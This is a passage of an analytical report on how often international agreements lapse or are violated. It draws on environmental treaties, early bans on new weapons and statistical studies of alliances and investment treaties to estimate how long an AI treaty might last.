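Members of the Montreal Protocol did not always comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Air measurements revealed the violation, which governments' own reports had not. It is unclear what could reveal a secret AI training run in a similar way.

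Making a treaty stricter can also drive members away. Ten countries concluded the 1946 whaling convention to keep whale stocks large enough to hunt. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no interest in whaling, and they set the limit for commercial catches to zero. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The members had changed the convention's purpose, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its rules to achieve its original purpose sooner. An AI treaty that began as a set of safety rules and turned into a ban could lose members as the whaling convention did.

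### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to bring their average emissions for 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. Each country had its own target. The protocol could take effect only once industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States stayed out, so the other members needed Russia, which ratified in late 2004. The protocol entered into force more than seven years after it was adopted.

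Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 a later government gave notice of withdrawal, saying that compliance would require buying billions of dollars of emission credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first round of limits ended. Canada therefore appears in the records as a lawful withdrawal rather than a violation.

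The countries that stayed bound by their first-round targets met them, although some had to buy credits. A week before Canada's exit, governments meeting in Doha adopted an amendment that set a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but refused new targets. Three-quarters of the parties had to accept the amendment before it could enter into force, which it did on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

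On its tenth anniversary in February 2015, the Kyoto Protocol was still legally in force and had lost one member. However, no binding emission limits were in force, because the first round had ended in the protocol's eighth year and the second had not yet taken legal effect. Whether Kyoto counts as a lapse therefore depends on whether the measure is the treaty's legal existence or its limits on emissions. Counting it as a lapse, along with the US exit from Paris, would raise the ten-year rate to 2 of 8, or 25%.

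European governments were already carrying out their second-round targets under their own laws, so many members kept limiting emissions without a binding international duty. For an AI treaty whose limits need periodic renewal, a forecast should therefore say whether it concerns the treaty, its limits or its members' behaviour. A company planning a data centre would care most about the limits.

### The Paris Agreement

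Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own climate target. It must submit a new plan every five years but has no legal duty to achieve the target. The agreement took effect less than a year after its adoption, much faster than the Kyoto Protocol did.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it. A country may give notice only after three years as a party, and the exit takes effect a year later, according to the text in the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025). The United States left on 4 November 2020, the first date the rules allowed and the day after the election that Trump lost, as 21st Century Chronicle reports. President Biden brought the country back 107 days later, on 19 February 2021.

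No founding member could have left before the agreement's fourth anniversary, so the absence of exits until then is not evidence that members were satisfied. A party later left but rejoined before the fifth anniversary, so whether the agreement counts as having lost a member by year five depends on whether the count includes parties that returned.

Trump moved to leave the Paris Agreement again on his first day back in office. The United States notified the UN on 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that by then the administration had closed the State Department's climate office and, for the first time, withheld national emissions data from the UN. A forecaster tracking missed reports would have seen American participation decline before the country legally left.

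No other government followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 nearly every other member was still in it, including Argentina, whose president is ideologically close to Trump, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). The withdrawal reduced membership by about 0.5%, but the loss is far larger when measured by past emissions, because the United States has produced nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

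#### Late plans

Only 13 of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties submitted new national climate plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The number had risen to 64 by the end of September and to more than 110 by the end of the climate conference in November.

Plans were also late in the previous round, so their lateness this time does not show a decline. Only about 75 parties had submitted new or updated plans by the end of 2020, when that round was due. Comparing the two rounds at year-end shows a rise in submissions. The deadline also came from a conference decision rather than the text of the agreement. Submission counts don't measure whether governments carry out their plans, and AP reports that global emissions have continued to grow.

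#### The US exit from the climate convention

On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would also leave the UN climate convention, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records that the United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and that its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. The convention will then be almost 33 years old. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes the United States as the first country to announce that it is leaving the convention.

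In mid-November 2026 the United States was therefore outside Paris but still a party to the convention. Several members of Congress attended that month's climate conference in Türkiye, and one said Democratic gains in the midterm elections were a chance to start working to rejoin Paris. Rejoining would be harder than in 2021. Only parties to the convention can join Paris, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), so a president who took office in 2029 would have to rejoin the convention first.

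The Senate unanimously approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and Presidents Obama and Biden relied on that approval to join the Paris Agreement without a new vote. Lawyers disagree about whether the 1992 approval would also cover a return to the convention. If it does not, a future president would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin.

A party that leaves the framework convention on climate change also leaves any agreements under it, so one notice can count as several withdrawals. The United States had already left Paris, but another government could leave the convention, Kyoto and Paris with one letter. If a framework treaty on AI had the same rule, a member that left over a dispute about the general treaty would also leave any agreements under it that set binding limits.

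### Whether environmental treaties last because they require little

A sceptic could argue that governments rarely leave environmental treaties because most of these treaties barely change what governments do. Political scientists use "depth" to mean the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, a standard definition that Laurens and colleagues quote.

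Kyoto provides some support for this argument, because it demanded much more of some members than of others. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, but its emissions were already about a third lower because its industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union, so it could remain a member without doing anything. Canada, which had one of the largest gaps between its target and its emissions, left. Japan also had a demanding target, but it stayed for the first round by buying emissions credits.

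Low demands are not enough to keep an environmental agreement's members. The Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target, yet the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, has left it twice. The Montreal Protocol has never lost a party, even though its members had to eliminate an entire class of industrial chemicals.

Montreal may have been less demanding than it looks, because some of the reduction in CFCs might have happened without a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. But these events don't explain the later, stricter rules as well, especially in developing countries that had been expanding their use of CFCs. Those countries joined after the fund offered to pay their costs.

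The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Such restrictions may help treaties grow. *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* finds that, across 647 environmental treaties, those that restrict trade tend to gain more amendments and more new members. This correlation may not be causal, since governments may add trade restrictions mainly to treaties they already care about.

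Large datasets cannot easily settle the argument, because depth is hard to measure. Laurens and colleagues score each treaty on eight yes-or-no items, such as whether it restricts production, trade or emissions. This score records that a limit exists, but not how far the limit is from what a country would have done anyway. Canada and Russia would get the same score for Kyoto, although the protocol required a large change from Canada and none from Russia.

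Montreal's record is probably best explained by compliance becoming affordable. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, so people could still have refrigerators. An AI company under a cap on computing power could also find substitutes, by using better algorithms and training data to build more capable systems with the same computing power. Finke expects such progress to continue under a cap. It would make the treaty easier for companies to tolerate, but it would also gradually defeat the cap's purpose. Most of the chemicals that replaced CFCs did far less damage to the ozone layer, but training a dangerous AI system more efficiently would not make it less dangerous.

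## Agreements made while a technology was still new

Most environmental treaties regulate industries that already exist. An AI treaty would partly restrict systems that nobody has built yet, so agreements made early in a technology's life may be a closer match. This set includes agreements in which states restricted a technology, or one use of it, before it was mature or before they had deployed it widely.

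The table lists twelve candidates. Years run from entry into force or, for the two agreements that were not treaties, from the day they began. The usefulness column records a judgement of whether at least one party already had a strong reason to want the technology.

| Agreement | What it restricted | Legal form and term | Began | Already useful to a party? | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
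| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Bombing from the air | Treaty, five years | 4 Sept 1900 | No | Expired | Expired; few great powers joined a renewal |
| Gas declaration, 1899 | Shells that spread poison gas | Treaty, unlimited | 4 Sept 1900 | No | In force | In force |
| Submarine and gas treaty, 1922 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships; gas | Treaty, unlimited | Never | Yes | Not in force | Not in force |
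| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | All nuclear tests | Parallel pledges, one year, then extended | Nov 1958 | Yes | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit; bases on the Moon | Treaty, unlimited | 10 Oct 1967 | No | In force | In force |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Treaty, unlimited | 18 May 1972 | No | In force | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | Treaty, unlimited | 26 Mar 1975 | Yes, to the Soviet Union | In force, secretly violated | In force, secretly violated |
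| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Altering weather or geology as a weapon | Treaty, unlimited | 5 Oct 1978 | No | In force | In force |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Claiming or freely mining the Moon | Treaty, unlimited | 11 July 1984 | No | In force | In force |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Treaty, unlimited | 30 July 1998 | Partly | In force | In force |
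| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Trade in living modified organisms | Treaty, unlimited | 11 Sept 2003 | Yes, to crop exporters | In force | In force |
| US–China cyber understanding, 2015 | Hacking to steal commercial secrets | Political commitment, no term | 25 Sept 2015 | Yes | Never revoked, but violated | Never revoked, but violated |

Three of the twelve fit the rule poorly. Navies had used submarines throughout the First World War, the nuclear powers had conducted more than 200 tests, and commercial hacking was routine by 2015. The set includes these three because AI could also be described as already in use but still changing fast.

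### How many lapsed or declined

Eleven of the twelve agreements took effect. The exception is the 1922 treaty, which required ratification by all five signatories, and France never ratified it. Its ban on gas reappeared in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which entered into force in 1928.

Of the eleven agreements, the balloon declaration and the test moratorium lapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention and the cyber understanding declined, because a main party to each broke its central promise. All four failures came within five years, so the five-year and ten-year rates are the same. No source publishes rates for this set, so the rates below are calculated from the table.

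| Outcome by year five, unchanged at year ten | All 11 | The 9 binding agreements | The 2 non-binding agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | 2 (18%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (50%) |
| Declined | 2 (18%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (50%) |
| Lapsed or declined | 4 (36%) | 2 (22%) | 2 (100%) |

Leaving out the two non-binding agreements, both of which failed, lowers the lapse rate from 18% to 11%. They may have failed because they were non-binding, or because they restricted things their parties were already doing on a large scale. Both agreements had both features, so it is impossible to tell from these two cases which one mattered.

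The rates are imprecise. Two lapses in eleven give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%, which includes the 26% found for arms-control agreements.

Counting from signature changes the five-year rate, because the balloon declaration expired five years after it entered into force but 6.1 years after governments signed it. From signature, 1 of 12 agreements (8%) had lapsed by year five and 2 of 12 (17%) by year ten. These lapses exclude the 1922 treaty, which never entered into force. Including it, 3 of 12 agreements (25%) were not in force ten years after signature.

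### The balloon declaration

Russia proposed a ban on bombing from balloons for the First Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale in earlier wars, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, but there was much speculation about what aircraft might do in future ones.

At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, a sub-committee voted for a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. William Crozier, a captain in the US delegation, then moved to limit the ban to five years, and the full committee agreed unanimously. Frederick Holls, another American delegate, explains the reasoning in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900). Balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might kill people with no part in the fighting, for no military advantage. But new inventions might change that, and a five-year term left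 governments free to reconsider.

The same conference considered several limits on weapons that armies did find useful, with much less success. Delegates unanimously rejected a ban on more powerful gunpowder and voted twelve to nine against a ban on new high explosives. A ban on automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted, received nine votes in favour and six against, with six abstentions. Russia was the only great power in favour, and the conference left the question to governments. Crozier said the United States did not think limits on military inventions helped peace.

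These votes suggest a selection bias in the whole set of agreements. Governments refused to restrict the inventions they expected to need, so the agreements that can be counted mostly cover technologies that were easier to give up.

The declaration entered into force on 4 September 1900 and ended for every party exactly five years later, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records. China did not ratify until November 1904, so it was bound for less than ten months. Britain never signed. The database lists no American ratification, although US treaty records show one.

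By the time governments met again in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had flown under power. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *The Peace Convention*, a press cable from that August in Papers Past, reports that thirty powers supported Belgium, nine abstained, and five dissented, including France and Russia. Germany would agree only if everyone else did.

Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewed declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification by France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia. When an Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911, the renewed ban bound neither side.

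The 1907 declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. Fiji joined it in 1973 by taking over Britain's commitment.

It is unclear how much the five-year term mattered. The declaration on gas, adopted at the same conference, had no time limit and was still in force when the First World War began. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and soon both sides were using gas. A permanent ban on bombing from balloons might likewise have stayed in force until 1914 and then been broken, in which case it would not count as a lapse but would not have prevented air raids either.

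The gas declaration also left a gap because it covered only "projectiles which have for their sole purpose the diffusion" of harmful gases (Chest of Books reprint), which excluded gas released from cylinders. Crozier had raised this kind of problem in the 1899 debate on expanding bullets, arguing that a ban on particular details of construction would lead weapon designers to find something just as cruel that the text did not mention. A treaty that capped the computing power used in a single AI training run would have the same weakness if developers could split the work into several runs.

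### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States and Britain to do the same.

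Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect a secret test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. President Eisenhower still found their report encouraging enough to announce, the day after they finished, that the United States would stop testing for a year if the others did. All three governments rushed through more tests in September and October before the moratorium began.

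The negotiators never settled how to verify a permanent ban. American officials wanted inspectors to visit sites where instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, disliked the idea of foreign inspectors and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. By early 1963, President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering two or three, but they never agreed on a number.

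The moratorium ended on either 31 December 1959, when the American pledge expired, or 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said on 29 December 1959 that the United States would be free to test once its pledge expired, but would announce any resumption first. The pledge had lasted fourteen months, and none of the three governments tested for another twenty. The agreement lapsed within five years on either date, so the choice does not affect the rate.

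American and Soviet military leaders had pressed for new tests throughout the pause. Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks and atmospheric testing the following spring. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two countries in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the three powers had held in the atmosphere in the six years to 1958. The pause only delayed some of the tests. Finke raises a similar concern about a fixed-term AI agreement, because developers who expected it to end could spend the time preparing to expand.

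In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October, two years and 39 days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, so the moratorium would narrowly count as a lapse even under a definition that allows a two-year gap. SIPRI listed 126 parties to the treaty in 2023.

Unlike the moratorium, the treaty lasted, and it required much less. Underground tests remained legal, and Burr and Montford write that the treaty helped make them routine. It removed most of the fallout, which the public cared about, and let the weapons laboratories continue their work. This partly supports the idea that states keep agreements that still let them do what they most want, although the treaty was also legally binding and easier to monitor.

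### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere in July 1969, and President Nixon ended the American programme that November. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for inspections (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). States signed the treaty in April 1972.

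A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. The Soviet Union was therefore in breach on the day the convention took effect in March 1975. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them disguised as civilian. At least seven could have switched to making weapons in a crisis and together produced thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

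One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. Until mid-1971 US agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. But Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this deception did not influence the decision.

Other governments had suspicions but no proof. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and in March 1980, days before the convention's fifth anniversary, the United States publicly asked whether a weapons facility was responsible. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The proof came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

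Over the next two years American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let the United States and Britain into its military laboratories, but talks on the visits broke down in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody abroad could tell whether the work had stopped.

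As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, a forecaster's assessment would have depended on when they made it. In 1985 the convention was ten years old, no state had left, and its only visible problem was an unresolved accusation. A forecaster who knew what is known now would record that same decade as a decline from the first day.

The Biological Weapons Convention has kept gaining members and had 190 in 2025, according to SIPRI. It still has no formal verification system. An Italian ambassador told a meeting in August 2026 that governments had put verification back on the agenda in 2022 after a "21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events, a publication that follows the convention. The US State Department raised concerns about Russia, North Korea, Iran and China in its 2025 compliance report, The Washington Times (2025) reports. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies having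 a stockpile or an illegal programme.

CBW Events points out that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared. The convention may still deserve some of the credit, though most states might have had little interest in such weapons anyway. For an AI treaty, the convention is mainly evidence about secrecy. A programme with dozens of facilities stayed hidden for well over a decade under a treaty without inspections, and people can also disguise AI work as something permitted.

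### The understanding on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The pledge did not cover hacking for other kinds of espionage. It was a political commitment with no inspections or end date, but it created a regular dialogue between senior officials. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and was considering sanctions as the summit approached.

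Intrusions did fall. FireEye, a US security company, reported in June 2016 that the Chinese groups it tracked broke into about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. FireEye suggested the causes included Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from Washington. Some groups may also have become better at avoiding detection, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

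Doubts about compliance arose almost immediately. CrowdStrike, another US security company, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter the networks of several American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement. It dated the first attempt to the day after.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data through companies that manage other firms' computer systems. According to the indictment, that campaign began in about 2014, so some of the theft may have continued throughout the agreement. China denied the accusations.

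The understanding counts as a decline by year five because the US government officially accused China in year four of breaking it, though neither side has formally revoked it. The fall in intrusions could mean that the agreement worked for two or three years. It could also mean that the threat of sanctions reduced theft, which returned when the threat faded or when Chinese agencies had reorganized. The data fit both explanations, partly because the two countries had not agreed on a way to measure compliance.

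### Whether bans last because the technology is of little use

The four cases suggest that governments keep a ban while they have little use for what it prohibits. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) lists relatively obsolete weapons among the areas where arms control has succeeded, and complex or dual-use technologies (with both civilian and military uses) among those with mixed results. The study draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and a review of ten treaties. Untested weapons resemble obsolete ones in that governments lose little by giving them up.

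Of the eleven agreements that took effect, six restricted something of little use to any party at the time. One of these six (17%), the balloon declaration, had lapsed or declined by year ten. The other five restricted something that at least one party already had reason to want, and three of them (60%) had lapsed or declined by then. If the four failures were distributed at random, at least three would fall in the second group about 20% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

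The judgements about usefulness are also disputable. American officials had concluded that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The main evidence that Soviet leaders disagreed is that they built them, so the argument is partly circular. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even the standard 900-page history could not settle why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack. Moving the Biological Weapons Convention to the group covering weapons of little use changes the comparison to 2 of 7 against 2 of 4, which removes much of the contrast.

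The Outer Space Treaty appears to fit the pattern well. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union could already hit each other with missiles launched from land and sea. Warheads in orbit would have cost more and been harder to maintain. The treaty allowed military satellites, which both governments valued, and missiles that pass through space. No party has left it in almost sixty years.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, came under pressure almost at once. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that would put a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had completed a full circle. The US government chose not to call this a violation, because the warhead would not stay in orbit and the tests carried no nuclear weapon. The Soviet military deployed the system in 1969. The treaty survived partly because the United States read it narrowly. In 2024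 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this and vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the ban. The treaty would face its first real test if such a weapon became useful.

The protocol on blinding lasers is better evidence against the pattern, because the technology worked. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable laser weapon at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing one that could be mounted on a rifle. The United States cancelled its weapon that October, as governments were adopting the protocol. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. Campaigners had persuaded many people that deliberately blinding soldiers was especially cruel, which suggests that moral revulsion can sustain a ban on a weapon with military value.

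But governments gave up little. The protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and armies had many other ways to disable a soldier. Governments kept the underlying technology and could still use lasers to aim weapons, measure distance or dazzle people temporarily.

A ban can also last when few of the states with the most to lose are bound by it, as with the mine ban. The Cartagena Protocol and the Moon Agreement have both stayed in force this way. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of genetically modified crops, never joined the protocol, although Brazil did. No country that had landed a spacecraft on the Moon joined the Moon Agreement.

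A technology can also become more useful after governments agree to restrict it. In 2012 Vladimir Putin named genetic and geophysical weapons among those Russia should develop. Leitenberg points out that genetic weapons would violate the Biological Weapons Convention and that the others on the list would conflict with the convention on environmental modification. As aircraft improved, most of the great powers that had accepted the balloon ban in 1899 did not join its renewal in 1907. The gas ban failed about fifteen years after it took effect, once armies had learned to use gas. AI has been changing much faster than either technology did, so a restriction that requires governments to give up little when they sign could require them to give up a lot well before its fifth anniversary.

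An AI treaty's likely lifespan would therefore depend on what it restricted. A ban on one use that no government currently wants would resemble the Outer Space Treaty. A cap on computing power for training would be closer to the test moratorium, because it would stop the leading states from continuing something they expect to benefit from.

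## Clauses and circumstances that go with longer or shorter life

How long a treaty lasts could depend on its legal form, its term, its inspections and how easily a member may leave, as well as on what it restricts. Two treaties with the same cap on computing power could therefore last for different lengths of time. A base rate averages over agreements with and without these features, so forecasters adjust it when they know more about a particular agreement.

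Researchers usually use a hazard ratio, which is the yearly risk of ending for agreements that have a feature divided by the risk for similar agreements that lack it. For example, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimates that security organizations had about 1.8 times the yearly risk of economic ones. Most such estimates come from a Cox model, a statistical method that compares the agreements ending at each age with all those that had survived to that age, while adjusting for other measured features.

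A hazard ratio doesn't multiply the ten-year rate directly. Suppose 60% of agreements end within ten years and some feature doubles the hazard. Doubling the rate would give 120%, which is impossible. The correct formula works on the share that survives:

share surviving with the feature = (share surviving without it)^(hazard ratio).

If 40% of agreements without a feature last ten years, and agreements with it face twice the hazard, then 0.4², or 16%, of those with the feature last ten years and 84% end. Simply doubling the percentage that end is a good approximation when that percentage is low. For example, doubling the hazard raises a 10% rate to 19%, almost the same as 20%.

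### Legal form

A US president can make a binding international commitment in two ways. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement usually needs only simple majorities in both houses of Congress, which often approve such agreements in advance through general legislation. In some areas the president can make one alone. International law treats both as treaties.

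Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared the durability of Senate-approved treaties and executive agreements, using 7,966 agreements that the State Department listed as in force between 1982 and 2012. Senate-approved treaties made up 5% of the agreements, and 20% of all the agreements ended during the period. In a Cox model that adjusted for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate, a typical agreement's chance of ending by the close of the period was about 14% if it was a Senate-approved treaty and 40% if it was an executive agreement.

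Nyarko also gives the probability of breakdown as 15% for Senate-approved treaties and 50% for executive agreements. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time, rather than probabilities. A cumulative hazard of 0.15 corresponds to a 14% chance of ending, and 0.50 corresponds to a 39% chance (1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39). If the risk were constant over thirty years, the ten-year rates would be about 5% for Senate-approved treaties and 15% for executive agreements.

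The State Department's list shows that an agreement ended but not why. An executive agreement that ended because its three-year research project was finished counts the same as one that a president abandoned. Nyarko does not adjust for whether an agreement had a fixed term, so part of the difference could arise because presidents use executive agreements for short-lived business.

Nyarko's explanation is that winning two-thirds of the Senate takes a lot of political effort, so presidents attempt it only for commitments they take seriously. Consistent with this, the advantage of Senate approval was slightly larger when the president had less support there (a hazard ratio of 0.27 instead of 0.31), though Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, Senate approval is partly a sign of existing commitment, and an AI treaty that a president forced through the Senate without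 that commitment might not last any longer than one without Senate approval.

Military alliances provide a separate test, with better data on how each agreement ended. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) followed 304 two-party alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A partner violated or abandoned 105 of them, and the partners renegotiated the main obligations of 75. Another 47 ran to their planned end, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force in 2001 or had continued under a new agreement with the same main obligations.

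The alliances that ran to their planned end lasted 7.9 years on average, while those that a partner violated lasted 8.8, so a short life is poor evidence that an agreement was unreliable.

The hazard ratios below are calculated from Leeds and Savun's coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means a higher risk.

| Feature or change | Hazard ratio for violation | Hazard ratio for renegotiation |
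|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by more than 10% | 2.5 (1.4 to 4.6) | 1.3 (0.6 to 2.7) |
| A member's political institutions have changed | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.0) | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| The alliance also covers non-military cooperation | 0.38 (0.23 to 0.63) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| The alliance required formal ratification | 0.80 (0.43 to 1.5) | 0.40 (0.14 to 1.2) |
| The text sets a term or conditions for ending | 0.97 (0.59 to 1.6) | 2.7 (1.0 to 7.1) |

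Ratification had no clear effect on violation, as the interval includes both a halving of the risk and a 50% increase. Ratified alliances seem to have been renegotiated less often, although that interval also includes no effect. An agreement would drop off the State Department's list when a new one replaced it, so some of the durability Nyarko found may only reflect the difficulty of changing Senate-approved treaties. That difficulty would be a drawback for an AI treaty whose technical limits need frequent updating.

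### Fixed terms and exit clauses

Alliances with a fixed term or stated conditions for ending were no more likely to end in violation than those without, but the partners were more likely to renegotiate them. The estimate for renegotiation is imprecise, with an interval that runs from almost no effect to a sevenfold increase. The result makes sense, though, because an approaching end date forces governments to decide what they want next.

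A fixed term therefore seems to affect when and how an agreement ends more than whether a partner breaks it. Finke suggests that an AI agreement could end with a conference where its members vote on whether to extend it, and considers this a simple option with good precedent.

Exit clauses differ in more ways than terms do. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on a range of subjects. According to *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024), she compares exit clauses by how much notice a departing state must give and how long the treaty continues to apply after it leaves. She explains these choices by the problem an agreement has to solve, such as members' possible temptation to cheat.

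Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed the notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke reports that four months' notice was at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten agreements required longer. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require twelve months' notice. These figures help negotiators judge what is normal, but they don't measure whether long notice makes an agreement last.

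Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 two-party investment treaties, in which governments promise to protect each other's investors. Some let a government leave at any time, while others bind it for an initial period of five years to several decades. The strictest allow exit only during a set window and renew automatically, so a government that misses the window has to wait for the next one.

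Exit clauses reliably affect when a lawful exit takes effect. In September 2012, South Africa announced that it would not renew its investment treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, but the treaty bound it until the following March. A delay can also give voters time to change the government, as it did when the United States first left the Paris Agreement. There is less reason to think they determine whether governments want to leave. Huikuri and Shim note that easy exit does not necessarily make exit more likely.

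Governments unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021. India (75), Ecuador (25) and Indonesia (21) accounted for 69% of these exits, so the total provides much less evidence than 176 independent decisions would.

### Shifts in power and changes of government

In Leeds and Savun's data, the hazard of violation was about 2.5 times as high once either member's share of world power, measured by a six-component index, had changed by more than 10% since the alliance began. The measure counts both gains and losses because Leeds and Savun expected either to cause trouble. A weaker state has less to offer its ally, and a stronger one needs less help.

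The hazard of violation was about 1.8 times as high when either member's political institutions had changed, for example from autocracy towards democracy. Ordinary elections don't count as such a change, so the finding is only weak evidence about the kind of political change that preceded the US exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement.

The result on shifts in power seems especially relevant to AI, since governments may agree to limit AI precisely because it could change the balance of power between them. But applying the hazard ratio of 2.5 to the arms-control rate of 26% would count some of the effect twice, because the agreements behind that rate also went through shifts in power, including the collapse of the Soviet Union.

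A shift in power may also matter because it allows a dissatisfied state to act. Most investment treaties let foreign investors claim compensation from governments, and developing countries have faced most of the claims. Across 2,623 of these treaties between 1962 and 2019, claims against the economically weaker partner made a treaty more likely to end or change mainly when that partner had been catching up since it signed. The effect was small, about 0.2 percentage points for one more claim after a catch-up like South Africa's with Germany between 1995 and 2014. Argentina had faced 62 claims, more than any other country, but had ended none of its investment treaties and renegotiated only one.

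For an AI treaty, this suggests watching members that accepted unfavourable terms because they were behind. If they caught up, they could demand better terms or leave. In the investment treaties, catching up mainly led to unilateral exits, while renegotiation was more common when the stronger state wanted a change.

### Precision, delegation and verification

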